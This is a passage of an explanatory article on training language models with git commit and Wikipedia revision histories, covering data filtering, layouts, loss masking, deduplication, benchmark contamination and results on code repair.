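# Learning from revision histories to train models that correct their own work

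## What a revision history is and why models are trained on it

A revision history is the ordered record of a document's or program's earlier versions, often with notes on why each change was made. Programmers keep these records with git, a tool that stores every saved state of a project, and Wikipedia keeps one for each article. Writers' successive drafts and logs of programmers' attempts at a problem are revision histories too. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, increasingly train their models on these records. They want the models to learn how code and prose change. They also hope that training a model on many corrections will lead it to correct its own mistakes and admit them, but this is much less certain.

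### A commit and an edit

Suppose a website shows ten search results to a page, and a programmer has written a function to work out how many pages it needs:

```
def page_count(results, per_page):
    return results // per_page
```

The double slash divides and rounds down. With 41 results the function returns 4, and the last result never appears. Somebody notices, changes the second line and saves a commit, which is one saved change to a code repository with a message describing it. The message might read "Count the partly filled last page". Git can then display the change as a diff, a listing of the lines that a change removes and adds:

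```
 def page_count(results, per_page):
-    return results // per_page
+    return (results + per_page - 1) // per_page
```

Now 41 results give 5 pages, and 40 still give 4. On many projects, the programmer would first open a pull request, which is a proposed set of commits that others discuss and then merge or reject. That discussion becomes part of the record.

A Wikipedia edit has much the same parts. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on why people revise, gives the example of an editor changing "She died from an illness" to "She died in 1949 from an illness". The editor might add an edit summary, a short note explaining the change, such as "add year of death". *Learning to Model Editing Processes* (Reid and Neubig, 2022) likens this note to a commit message. *RewriteLM* (2023) describes a rewriting model whose developers took the old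 text, the new text and the summary from Wikipedia's records and treated the summary as the instruction.

The commit repairs a mistake, but the Wikipedia edit doesn't, because the first sentence was already true. Lan and colleagues list factual correction as one of several purposes for an edit, along with fixing grammar, formatting, adding information and simplifying. A revision history therefore contains mistakes and their repairs, mixed in with many ordinary additions.

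### How a model learns from text

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in real text. Training does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, summed over the text.

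Developers train models in stages. Pretraining uses a very large general collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example outputs, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training adjusts it towards those that score higher, such as programs that pass their tests. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and the fine-tuning that makes a model an assistant or agent. Long revision records fit well there because they can be too long for pretraining. As Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) explain in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, pretraining usually handles 4,000 to 8,000 tokens at a time, while a repository or its commit history can run to hundreds of thousands. Their midtraining at NVIDIA handles 256,000.

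A loss mask marks tokens that the model reads but does not learn to produce. In symbols, the loss becomes

loss = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 for a masked token and 1 for any other. Singhal and colleagues mask commit hashes (the long identifiers git assigns), authors and dates in their commit data, since nobody needs a model that guesses hashes.

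When a text contains mistakes, a developer can use a mask to train the model on the corrections without training it to make the mistakes. In the page-count function, for example, the developer could mask the faulty line and leave the corrected one unmasked. *Reviser* (2026), which presents a model that writes by moving a cursor, uses this method. In its training examples, a wrong token appears before one token in twenty. The mask covers the wrong token, so the model learns only to delete it and type the right one.

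Such masks may not be necessary. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models on computer-generated school maths problems in which up to half of the solution steps had an error inserted, immediately followed by its correction. Even without a mask, the models seldom wrote wrong steps, and they solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. The problems were artificial and the errors perfectly labelled, though, and git histories are much messier.

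### The argument from finished text

Ye and colleagues also argue for such data by pointing out that people rarely write a wrong sentence and then immediately write a correction. If they notice the mistake, they delete it, so the article that reaches the internet shows neither the mistake nor its correction. Training on such articles therefore gives a model many examples of correct sentences but very few of errors followed by corrections.

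Training sets for code have the same gap. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) describes a file in a five-year-old project that has 30 versions in its history. For most of the last decade, training sets included only the latest snapshot of each repository, so a model would have seen only the last of those versions. Thirty is a high number, but multiple versions are common. In a random sample of 306 active public repositories, Chopra found that the median source file had 7.

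Reid and Neubig state the point formally. Let x₀ be the blank page and x_N the current version of a document. An ordinary language model learns p(x_N), the probability of the final text. A model of the history learns

p(x₀, …, x_N) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

so that it predicts every version from the ones before it. Adding up the probabilities of all the histories that could end in x_N gives back p(x_N), which means that the ordinary model's task sits inside this larger one. Earlier edits do help to predict later ones. When Reid and Neubig let their model see several past edits, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts) fell by as much as 11.3% compared with a version that saw no editing history.

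Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, try to reconstruct the thinking behind a text rather than its earlier drafts. They regard web text as the compressed result of a long thought process, and had GPT-4o-mini guess the missing thoughts and insert them into mathematical web pages. A model with 1.1 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) trained on the expanded pages solved 25.4% of the problems in a standard maths benchmark, compared with 5.7% for one trained on the same amount of raw text. Much of that gain probably comes from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge, because training on pages it had only paraphrased in a step-by-step style raised the score to 19.4%.

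Thoughts of this kind are invented, whereas recorded versions really existed. But a commit is itself a small piece of finished text, because the programmer saves when the code seems to work and keeps no record of what they tried and discarded before that. Revision histories therefore only partly close the gap that the argument describes.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* that checking a result and backing out of a failing approach are infrequent even in mathematical text. They used a language model to classify 200,000 documents from two collections. To test whether this rarity does harm, they gave two small models, Qwen and Llama, identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a number puzzle. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Unlike Llama, Qwen already checked and backtracked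 before the training, and reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that already appears in successful attempts. Llama caught up with Qwen when it was first trained on 8.3 million tokens of maths text rich in these habits, but improved little when it was first trained on a matching set of text poor in them.

That experiment is good evidence that the scarcity matters. However, it covers only two small models and one game, and a language model had rewritten the helpful text, so it does not directly test revision histories.

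Models pretrained on ordinary text do sometimes correct themselves, so the argument is also easy to overstate. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that a pretrained Qwen model reconsidered its own reasoning in about 0.6% of its answers to maths problems. The rate rose to 18.6% when the model was given another model's reasoning, cut off just before that model reconsidered. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, tested models saved partway through pretraining by giving them faulty reasoning followed by the word "Wait," and found that models recovered more often the longer they had trained. Revision data would therefore only have to make an existing but rarely used skill more frequent and more reliable.

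### Four abilities under one name

"Self-correction" and "learning to revise" can refer to at least four abilities, which the page-count function helps to pull apart.

Editing a given text means changing what somebody else supplies, as when a user pastes in the faulty function and asks for the last page to count, and the model rewrites the line. In correction after feedback, the model fixes its own output using information about the fault, such as a failed test with 41 results. In correction without feedback, which researchers call intrinsic, the model has to find the fault itself. A bare request to look again usually still counts as intrinsic, since it doesn't indicate whether the answer is wrong. Acknowledgment is a model's explicit, true statement that something it said or did earlier was wrong, in this case that its first version dropped the last page.

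Papers do not always distinguish how a model learned to correct its work from what help it gets when correcting it. The benchmark paper *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) sorts methods into intrinsic, external and fine-tuned correction. Intrinsic and external describe the help a model gets, while fine-tuned describes how it acquired the ability, so the categories overlap. The paper also lists Reflexion under both intrinsic and external correction.

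A model that can correct its work in one setting may not be able to in another, and the most obvious difference between settings is whether the model gets feedback. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works well with reliable outside feedback, but that no study had shown it working on general tasks when the only feedback came from prompting the model itself. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) has since found gains without feedback, though they depend heavily on how easily a model can check an answer. On logic puzzles where checking is simple, reviewing its answers raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 35% to 65%. On the multiple-choice part of a hard reasoning benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

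Finding an error and fixing it are separate skills, and a model can do better at either one. *Physics of Language Models* describes models that had been trained only on error-free maths. Very light fine-tuning taught them to detect their own wrong steps with over 99% accuracy, yet light fine-tuning on errors and corrections did not significantly improve their answers. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports the reverse for a Claude model, which detected 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%. This is possible because a model can solve the problem again and reach a better answer without locating the mistake.

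Essential AI's researchers distinguish explicit reflection, where the output identifies the earlier mistake, from implicit reflection, where the output gives the right answer without mentioning the mistake. A benchmark that scores only final answers would not distinguish between the two. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that models can retract their own wrong answers but seldom do.

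### Own errors and foreign errors

A model's own (on-policy) errors are mistakes that it would itself produce, while foreign (off-policy) errors come from a person, another model or a script. The errors in a human revision history are all foreign. For example, the rounding fault in the page-count function is a typical human slip. A model trained on its repair might never make that mistake, but might make others that no programmer would.

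The difference between a model's own errors and foreign ones can be large in practice, and training can in effect make a model's old errors foreign to it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a model fine-tuned on a fixed set of corrections. It got better at correcting answers sampled from it before fine-tuning, but substantially worse at correcting the answers it gave afterward.

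Essential AI's researchers tested whether partly trained models could recover from planted errors and from their own, using 240 pairings of a model with a set of problems. The model recovered at least once from planted errors in 231 pairings and from its own in 154. The gap suggests that models have more trouble correcting their own errors, but the own-error sets kept only questions that every saved version of a model at that size had got wrong, and these were presumably harder.

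Where an error appears does not always show who made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same scripted mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The model did not produce the mistake in either case, yet models correct it far more often when it seems to come from the user. Tsui attributes this to the scarcity of corrections in fine-tuning data.

This matters for scalable oversight, which means methods that let people supervise AI work too large or too hard for them to check unaided. A model that edits other people's text well gives supervisors some help, but one that finds its own errors unprompted and reports them truthfully would help far more. A proposal to record researchers' drafts as they write them is based on this reasoning.

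## Turning edit histories into training data

A developer has to turn a git repository or a Wikipedia page history into text before a model can learn from it. That means deciding which edits to collect, which to discard, how to lay out the old and new versions, which tokens to mask, and which duplicates and benchmark answers to remove. Much of a history is copied text, spam or one person's preference for a different word, and the rules that filter these out can also remove real corrections.

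### Collecting the edits

In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe CommitPack, a collection of 57.7 million commits in 350 programming languages. They started from a public log of GitHub activity, kept projects whose licences allow commercial use, and downloaded the changed file as it stood before and after each commit. They skipped any commit that touched more than one file, partly to make sure that the commit messages were specific. This rule also drops bug fixes that come with a test in a second file, which careful programmers often add.

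Other developers select data by repository. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a code model trained on 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks), 10 forks (copies made by other users), 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. Singhal and colleagues collected 12.1 million merged pull requests from repositories with at least 10 stars. They also collected complete file histories from 6,550 repositories.

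Git does not record the order in which a programmer made the changes inside one commit. *Coeditor* (2023) presents a model that predicts each change from the earlier ones in the same commit, so its developers had to guess the order. They assumed that people edit a file from top to bottom and change a module before the modules that import it.

Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of every page before and after each edit, but a few popular pages have enormous histories. In *Corpora Generation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2019), Lichtarge, Alberti and colleagues therefore kept only log₁.₅(n) pairs of successive snapshots from a page with n revisions. A page with 30 revisions supplies about 8 pairs, and one with 10,000 supplies about 23. This cut the data 20-fold.

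Until recently, anyone collecting code commits could assume that people had written nearly all of them. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change code with little supervision. In projects with at least one commit credited to an agent, the share of such commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, not counting routine bots. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found traces of agents in 72% of projects started after August 2025, compared with 26% of older ones. Among projects with traces, the median share of AI-assisted commits was near 30% in new projects and about 10% in older ones. Many agents leave no trace, so the true shares are probably higher. *The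 Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) counted 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier.

A new commit history therefore partly records mistakes and repairs made by models. Unless the model being trained made those mistakes itself, it is still learning from another model's mistakes. These may resemble its own more closely than human mistakes do, but none of these studies tests that.

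### Filtering

Most commit messages make poor instructions. A message like "fix stuff" could describe many different changes, so training on it teaches a model to guess. For their fine-tuning set, Muennighoff and colleagues kept only commits whose message starts with a capitalised command such as "Verify", has several words and does not refer to anything outside the commit. These and some further filters left about 700,000 of the 57.7 million commits, or 1.2%. Fine-tuning on even a small sample of these made a code model much better at fixing bugs.

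*StarCoder* (2023), which presents an earlier code model, describes looser filters. Its developers removed commits that had empty messages or looked automated. They kept half of the changes of two lines or fewer and a tenth of those spanning 200 lines or more. Sampling, filtering and cropping reduced about 4 terabytes of commits to 64 gigabytes, roughly 4% of the training mix.

Rules against small changes help remove version-number updates and typo fixes, but many repairs are small too. The page-count fix from the previous section removes one line and adds one, so it would have had an even chance of being dropped. Singhal and colleagues discard pull requests that change three lines or fewer, unless they are linked to an issue (a bug report or request).

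For pull requests that do have a linked issue, a language model judge in their pipeline reads the issue, the discussion and the patch, and either passes the pair or assigns it one of seven faults. The faults include a link to the wrong issue, a partial fix, an issue too vague to act on, and a pull request that does much more than the issue requires. The developers then repair some of the faulty pairs, for example by linking the right issue or separating out the unrelated changes.

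For Wikipedia, the developers of *RewriteLM* filtered mainly by edit summary, and each of their rules discards something different:

- They dropped edits with "revert" or "vandalism" in the summary. This removes the edits that undo damage, but not necessarily the damage itself, since vandals seldom label their work. Other filters have to catch that.
- They dropped format-only edits, such as putting a name in bold or adding a link, which change how a page looks or connects but not its wording.
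- They dropped edits where the old text had two sentences or fewer, because they wanted substantial rewrites. Many corrections of a single date or name must go with these.
- They used a second model to look for statements in one version that the other does not support, and repaired or dropped such pairs. Rewriting should preserve meaning, so this makes sense for their purpose. But a factual correction changes the meaning by design, and adding "in 1949" to a sentence about someone's death would probably fail the check.

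Some of the remaining summaries were empty or irrelevant, and others described only what was wrong with the old text. The developers therefore picked out summaries that began with a suitable verb, such as "make the text easier to read", trained a small model to write instructions in that style, and used it to write a new instruction for every pair. This gives a model clearer instructions to follow, but it also replaces notes in which a person had identified a fault. A developer who wanted a model to recognise faults would want to keep those notes.

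Dropping reverts raises a similar problem. *RACE* (2022), a paper on generating commit messages, uses a collection from which rollback commits had already been removed, and the judge used by Singhal and colleagues counts a revert as a fault. But a revert is one of the few kinds of edit that explicitly reject an earlier one, and its message often gives the reason. Filtering out reverts therefore seems to remove many explicit corrections, though this is an inference, as none of these papers counts the corrections lost. The number may be modest in git. Khosravani and Mockus found that 1.6% of human commits were later reverted in projects that use the agent Claude Code. Some reverts also don't correct a mistake, such as when a team withdraws a working feature because the release isn't ready.

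### Why an edit is not always an improvement

The later version in a revision history is not always better than the earlier one. Lichtarge and colleagues wanted grammar corrections but filtered lightly to keep as much data as possible. In the resulting 4.1 billion words, the vast majority of edits were not grammar corrections. Some were spam, some changed the meaning drastically, and some fixed one error while leaving another. In one example, an editor shortens "a county (a cadastral division) in Queensland" to "a county in Queensland". The new version is easier to read but less informative, so whether it is better depends on the reader.

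Edit wars are especially bad for training because they produce contradictory examples. If one editor changes A to B and another changes it back, the history contains both A→B and B→A, with the second version in each pair as the target. A model trained on both learns that either version may need to be replaced with the other. Differences in taste cause the same problem more slowly, as when one editor prefers "however" and the next prefers "but".

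Commits can also mix purposes. A programmer may fix a bug, rename a variable and tidy some spacing, then save it all under a message that mentions only the bug. Even a single block of changed lines can mix several kinds of edit. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits*. A programmer inserted two lines and made a small change to the line below them, but Git's diff shows one line removed and three added, as though one line had become three. They found such mixtures in 18% of changed blocks across 38,000 commits. When they labelled each line separately as kept, replaced or deleted, and marked insertions between lines, their model became 7.4% better at generating edits.

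Data with this kind of noise is still useful for training. Lichtarge and colleagues trained a grammar model on their noisy Wikipedia pairs, then fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of proper corrections, and it scored about 56 on a standard test. The same model scored about 32 when trained on the small set alone. After training on the noisy pairs, the model still needed the cleaner examples to learn which kind of edit to make.

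### What the model has to predict

The simplest layout, used in CommitPack, pairs the whole file before a change with the whole file after it. Most of the new file repeats the old one. Chopra found that in the median repository of the same random sample of 306, only 8.7% of the text in changed files was new. In a set of mature projects, the figure was 1.9%. A model that has to predict the entire new file is therefore trained mostly to copy.

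Chopra's example of a file edited 30 times shows how much the layout matters. Suppose the file has 200 lines of ten tokens each, and each edit replaces ten neighbouring lines, or 5% of the file. The 30 edits add 3,000 tokens of new text. The table gives rough token totals for four layouts, ignoring commit messages.

| Layout | What the model predicts | Total tokens | Share that is new text |
|---|---|---|---|
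| Whole file before and after | The complete new file | 120,000 | 2.5% |
| Window around the change | The new lines and some of their neighbours | 25,000 | 12% |
| Diff | The lines removed and added, with three unchanged lines on either side | 7,800 | 38% |
| Full sequence of versions | Each diff in turn, then the finished file | 11,800 | 25% |

The first layout stores 60 copies of the file, two for each edit. The window layout follows *StarCoder*, which used only 0 to 32 lines around the change in 80% of its examples to avoid spending computation on copying, and the full file in the rest. But the reason for a change may lie outside the window, for example in a function defined 100 lines earlier.

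Diffs are shorter still, but they leave even less for the model to go on, so developers usually put some context before them. For each commit, *Seed-Coder* gave the model the commit message, the project's README file, its directory structure and the five most relevant files found by a text search. The model had to predict which files to change as well as the changes themselves. This is closer to a programmer's job, where finding the right place to edit is often a large part of the work. The context makes each example long again, though the model only has to read it, not reproduce it.

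The full sequence is the only one of the four layouts that keeps the edits together and in order. Singhal and colleagues build it by writing out the file's first state, then every commit from oldest to newest, then the final state. They keep a history only if replaying its commits reproduces the final file byte for byte. Otherwise the model would learn to predict a final state that does not follow from the edits. Most of these histories are much shorter than the one in the example, with a median of 3 commits and a maximum of 59.

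Chopra also considers a more compact layout, which stores the current code once and adds only the lines that each commit introduced. In mature projects, this takes 5.9 times the space of the current code, compared with 89 times for storing every version in full. But it omits the lines that each commit removed. This makes it unsuitable for teaching correction, because the training data would contain the repairs without the mistakes.

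### Masking

A developer can also reduce the copying without changing the layout by masking the unchanged lines. This saves less computation than using a window, because the model still has to process those lines.

Singhal and colleagues mask a larger share of the tokens in multi-file examples than in single-file histories. The multi-file examples show several files before and after a pull request. The model learns to produce the old files, the diffs and, from the new files, only the changed lines with two lines of context, which together make up 51% of the tokens. In the single-file histories, it learns to produce the messages, the diffs and the final state, or 91% of the tokens, because these documents contain little repetition. Since the old files in the multi-file examples count towards the loss, the model also learns to produce the code as it was before the repair, including its faults.

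### Removing repeats

Developers normally remove duplicate documents before training, because repeats waste computation and can make a model worse. The simplest method compares hashes, short fingerprints that differ whenever two files differ at all. It removes none of the 30 versions in the example, since no two are identical. For some commit collections, developers compare the changes instead, but that also removes nothing here because all 30 changes are different.

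Large training projects also use a tool that looks for near-duplicates. It cuts each file into overlapping runs of five tokens and measures how many runs two files share:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the two files' sets of runs, and J, the Jaccard similarity, goes from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. The tool estimates J from fingerprints, which is much faster than computing it exactly. In the example, successive versions share about 1,900 runs out of 2,100, so J is about 0.9. The tool links every pair above a cut-off, commonly 0.7, and keeps one file from each linked group. Versions 1 and 30 may have little in common, but a chain of small edits connects them, so all 30 can fall into one group, in which case the tool discards 29 of them.

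Until now, developers have run this tool on single snapshots of repositories. In November 2026, Chopra reported the results of running it on whole histories with a widely used script from BigCode, the project behind StarCoder. A typical history held the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code in the random sample and 89 in a set of 25 mature projects. The script reduced both numbers to about two.

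However, the version the script kept was often out of date. It kept the current version of only 52% of files in the random sample and 40% in ten mature projects. The script keeps whichever member of a group comes first in its input, regardless of date. Chopra supplied the versions in order of their hashes, which is effectively random with respect to time, so a different input order would give different percentages.

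Sorting the versions by date, newest first, before running the script fixes this, because the first member of each group is then the most recent. In Chopra's test, this kept the current version of 94% of files, and the surviving text in the random sample grew only from 2.0 to 2.1 times the size of the current code. Chopra did not train any models to see whether sorting helps, but the argument for it is strong. An old version lacks every later bug fix and may use functions that no longer exist, and sorting needs only a date for each version.

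It is less certain how much the repeats harm training. Chopra estimates from earlier research on exact repeats that a file seen 26 times is worth about 13 new files. Nobody knows whether this holds for near-copies, and for a model meant to learn revision they aren't really repeats, because each contains a different edit. Chopra recommends this kind of deduplication only for collections of whole files. If the training examples are edits, a developer should keep every version and reduce the copying with windows or masks, because deduplication would remove most of the history the developer set out to collect.

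### Removing benchmark answers

Developers test coding models on SWE-bench, which contains 2,294 real GitHub issues that a model must resolve by changing the code. The fixes that the projects' programmers merged are public. If a model's training data includes those projects' histories, it may include the fixes, and the model's score would then partly reflect memorization.

A fix appears at most once in each file it changed in a single snapshot, but a history also includes the later versions that keep it. If version 22 of the example file contains the fix, versions 23 to 30 probably do too. Chopra checked for this repetition in SWE-bench's 12 repositories, counting a later version if it contained at least 90% of the fix's substantial added lines word for word. The median fix survived in 18 later versions on the main line of development, and in 24 when Chopra included every branch. The test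 is less reliable for very short fixes, because the same lines can occur by coincidence, but such fixes are under a quarter of the total.

Deleting the fixed file by its hash removes one version and leaves the other 18. Removing near-duplicates doesn't solve the problem either, because the tool always keeps one file from each group, and sorting newest first makes the kept file more likely to contain the fix. So a developer has to search separately for the text of each fix in every version on every branch.

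Running this search before deduplication requires covering the entire history, but keeps the newest version without the fix available for training. There is far less text to search after deduplication, but deleting the surviving copy may leave no recent version of the file. Chopra worked this out from the tool's rules and did not run the search at either point. Chopra also did not measure how much the surviving fixes raise benchmark scores.

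Singhal and colleagues take a simpler approach and remove all the repositories used in several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench. This excludes the histories of some unusually well-maintained projects. It also depends on finding every copy, because filtering by repository name misses a project that someone has copied into another.

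## Learning to predict code changes from commits

The simplest way to train a model on a commit is to show it the old code and the commit message and have it predict the new code. The model learns

p(new code | old code, message)

and the loss for one commit is

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | old code, message, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the new code. This is ordinary next-token prediction, except that the message now works as an instruction and the old code as the thing to change.

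### What the loss rewards

The page-count commit changes `return results // per_page` to `return (results + per_page - 1) // per_page` and leaves the rest of the function the same. Suppose a model gives each copied token a probability of 0.99, so that each adds about 0.01 to the loss. After `return`, though, it gives most of the probability to `results` again and only 0.02 to the opening bracket. That bracket adds 3.9 to the loss, as much as nearly 400 copied tokens. If training raises the bracket's probability to 0.5, it adds only 0.7. The numbers are invented, but they show why learning the repair can greatly reduce the loss of a model that merely copies the bug.

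The loss compares text and doesn't run the code. `math.ceil(results / per_page)` also gives 5 pages for 41 results, but a model that gives a high probability to it could have as high a loss on this example as one that gives a high probability to a wrong formula. This matters less over many commits, since different programmers fix similar bugs in different ways.

Every example in the data contains a change, because Muennighoff and colleagues removed commits that left the code as it was, such as those that only renamed a file. This makes sense for teaching a model to edit, but a model trained only on these examples never sees a case where the right answer is to leave the code alone.

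Developers can also train on the whole record, in the order old code, message, new code. Without a mask, the model then learns the product

p(old code) × p(message | old code) × p(new code | old code, message)

The last factor is the editing task. The middle factor, predicting the message from the code alone, is more interesting for self-correction because the model has to guess what a programmer would want to change, which is sometimes a fault in the code.

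### Commits as instructions

Researchers had trained models on commits before 2023. *CommitBART* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) pretrained a model on 7.99 million commits in seven programming languages. Muennighoff and colleagues extended this work to instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. Commits provided pairs that people had already written, while other developers at the time were getting theirs from OpenAI's models, whose terms restricted how the pairs could be used.

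The full CommitPack collection takes up almost 4 terabytes, while its filtered subset, CommitPackFT, takes up 2 gigabytes and covers 277 languages. Both draw on GitHub records that end in 2016. In addition to the filters on messages, a limit of 768 tokens on the old and new code combined cut the average old file from about 3,270 words to 59, so that less of each example is unchanged code. The remaining edits are small. According to Zi, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *AgentPack*, the median edit adds and removes 4 lines in total and has a 43-character message.

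The fine-tuning used very little of this data. Muennighoff and colleagues mixed 5,000 random commits in six languages with 8,587 samples from OASST, a collection of chat dialogues that contains little code. They included the dialogues because a model trained only on answers written in code will write code even when a user asks for an explanation. They fine-tuned StarCoder, a 16-billion-parameter code model, on this mixture and called the result OctoCoder.

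The HumanEvalPack benchmark extends HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, to three tasks in six programming languages. In the synthesis task, which is the original HumanEval, the model writes a function from a description. In the explanation task, it describes a function, then rebuilds the function from its own description. In the repair task, HumanEvalFix, it receives a faulty function, the unit tests (small programs that check the function's output) and a request to fix the function.

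One of the researchers added the bugs to the correct solutions by hand, one per problem in each language, or 984 in all. The faulty code still runs but fails at least one test. In the first problem, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The faulty version subtracts one number from the other but doesn't take the absolute value, so a difference of −5 counts as very close. The score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt passes every test, so any repair that works counts.

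### Repair and synthesis

Fine-tuning on commits improved code repair but not code synthesis. The table gives StarCoder's Python scores after fine-tuning on different data. Each of the three mixtures added about 5,000 examples to the same dialogues, so the amount of data doesn't explain the differences between them.

| Fine-tuning data | Repair | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 33.6% |
| Chat dialogues | 23.1% | 46.4% |
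| Dialogues and instructions written by StarCoder | 24.9% | 46.2% |
| Dialogues and examples from existing code datasets | 28.4% | 45.0% |
| Dialogues and commits | 30.4% | 46.2% |

Adding commits to the dialogues raised the repair score by 7.3 points and did not change the synthesis score. The repair result is more relevant here because repair is the closer proxy for correction. The gain is plausible, since GPT-4 classified around a fifth of the Python commits as bug fixes, and Muennighoff and colleagues think the commits taught the model to make small, targeted changes. However, the lead over the existing code datasets is only 2 points, or about three of the 164 problems. Most of the rise in the repair score from 8.7% came with the dialogues, which contain hardly any code.

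That starting score is also misleading. StarCoder's pretraining data already included commits, and when the researchers prompted it in the layout used for those commits, without any fine-tuning, it repaired 32.7% of the Python bugs. Across all six languages it averaged 30.5%, compared with 27.0% for OctoCoder. So the model could already repair code about as well as it ever would in these tests, and the fine-tuning mainly let people ask for a repair in ordinary words.

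There was no version of StarCoder pretrained without commits, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the skill. In the closest test, Muennighoff and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.1 billion parameters only on commits, using 131 billion tokens including repeats. It repaired 3.2% of the Python bugs, while a model of the same design repaired 6.5% after the same amount of training without this commit data. The researchers suspect that the model was too small, and that learning six languages rather than three weakened its Python.

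The format of the edits also mattered when the same small design, pretrained in the usual way, was fine-tuned on commits. When the target was the whole new file, the model's Python repair score fell from 7.1% to 3.8%, although its JavaScript and Java scores rose. When the target was only the numbered lines that changed, it scored about 10% in all three languages.

A model can also pass a repair test without finding the bug. GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, wrote 86.6% of the Python functions correctly from a description. It repaired only 47.0% of the faulty functions when given the tests, but 88.4% when given the description instead. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that a model with the description can simply write the function again and ignore the faulty version. The version with tests is therefore the better measure of repair, though a model can still work out from the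 tests what the function should do and write it from scratch.

When models failed, they often returned the faulty function unchanged, or fixed nothing and added a new bug. They had the most trouble with bugs that required deleting code. OctoCoder repaired 34.7% of the functions that used a wrong value, but only 16.9% of those with excess code, such as a stray `+ 1.0` at the end of a line. Commits may give too little practice at deletion, since the new code in CommitPackFT is on average about a third longer than the old. But WizardCoder, which was trained on instructions generated by OpenAI's models instead of commits, did even worse on excess code, at 11.0%.

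All these models and their data are now old. Zi and colleagues have since collected 1.8 million edits that people made with coding agents between April and October 2025. The median edit changes 81 lines and has a 383-character description, nearly ten times as long as a typical message in the older datasets. They found that models fine-tuned on these edits can outperform models fine-tuned on the earlier human commits. One likely reason is that agents describe what they changed and why in some detail, while many programmers write very little.

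### Predicting which files to change

Both CommitPack and HumanEvalFix give the model the right piece of code to work on. The training examples for *Seed-Coder*, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company ByteDance, also require it to find the right files. Its 74 million commits came to about 100 billion tokens, with this objective:

p(paths, changes | message, context) = p(paths | message, context) × p(changes | paths, message, context)

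The context is the project information described in the previous section, such as the directory structure. For the page-count fix, the model would be given "Count the partly filled last page" and the project's file names, and would have to write a path such as `search/pagination.py` before writing any code. If it assigned most of the probability to the page template instead, the first factor would be small and the loss high, even if it could repair the function well given the right file.

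The model was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens. The early data was single files and web pages about code, and commits were included only in the last trillion tokens. The model was then fine-tuned on about 3 million instructions, and after that trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

The finished model did well at fixing real issues. On SWE-bench Verified, it resolved 19.2% of the issues when a fixed procedure told it when to locate the fault, when to write the repair and when to check it. Working as an agent without that procedure, it resolved 11.2%. Qwen3-8B, the best of the other models of similar size, managed 14.6% with the procedure and at most 8.6% as an agent. (Much larger and newer models now score far higher, so only the comparison between small models is of interest here.)

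*Seed-Coder* attributes this result partly to the commits, which it says help the model locate and repair faults, and partly to the model's skill at following instructions. It does not test this explanation by training the same model without the commits. The other small models differ from Seed-Coder in almost every respect, including the amount and quality of ordinary code they learned from, so comparing them with it cannot isolate the effect of the commits.

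One comparison does fit the explanation. On CanItEdit, where the model edits code supplied in the prompt, Seed-Coder and the slightly larger Yi-Coder tied at 50.5%. But on SWE-bench Verified, Yi-Coder resolved none of the issues with the fixed procedure and 1.6% as an agent, so being good at editing supplied code was clearly not enough. Commit data that includes file paths could explain the difference, but so could Yi-Coder failing to follow the required output format.

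*Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) reports tests that vary the edit format and the linked issues separately, which comes closer to isolating the effect of each.

### Predicting edits, including none

Code editors now suggest a programmer's next edit based on recent ones. If somebody renames `per_page` to `page_size` in the first line of the page-count function, the editor might suggest the same change in the second. Programmers don't write a commit message before each change, so the model has no instruction to work from, and it also has to predict whether to suggest anything at all.

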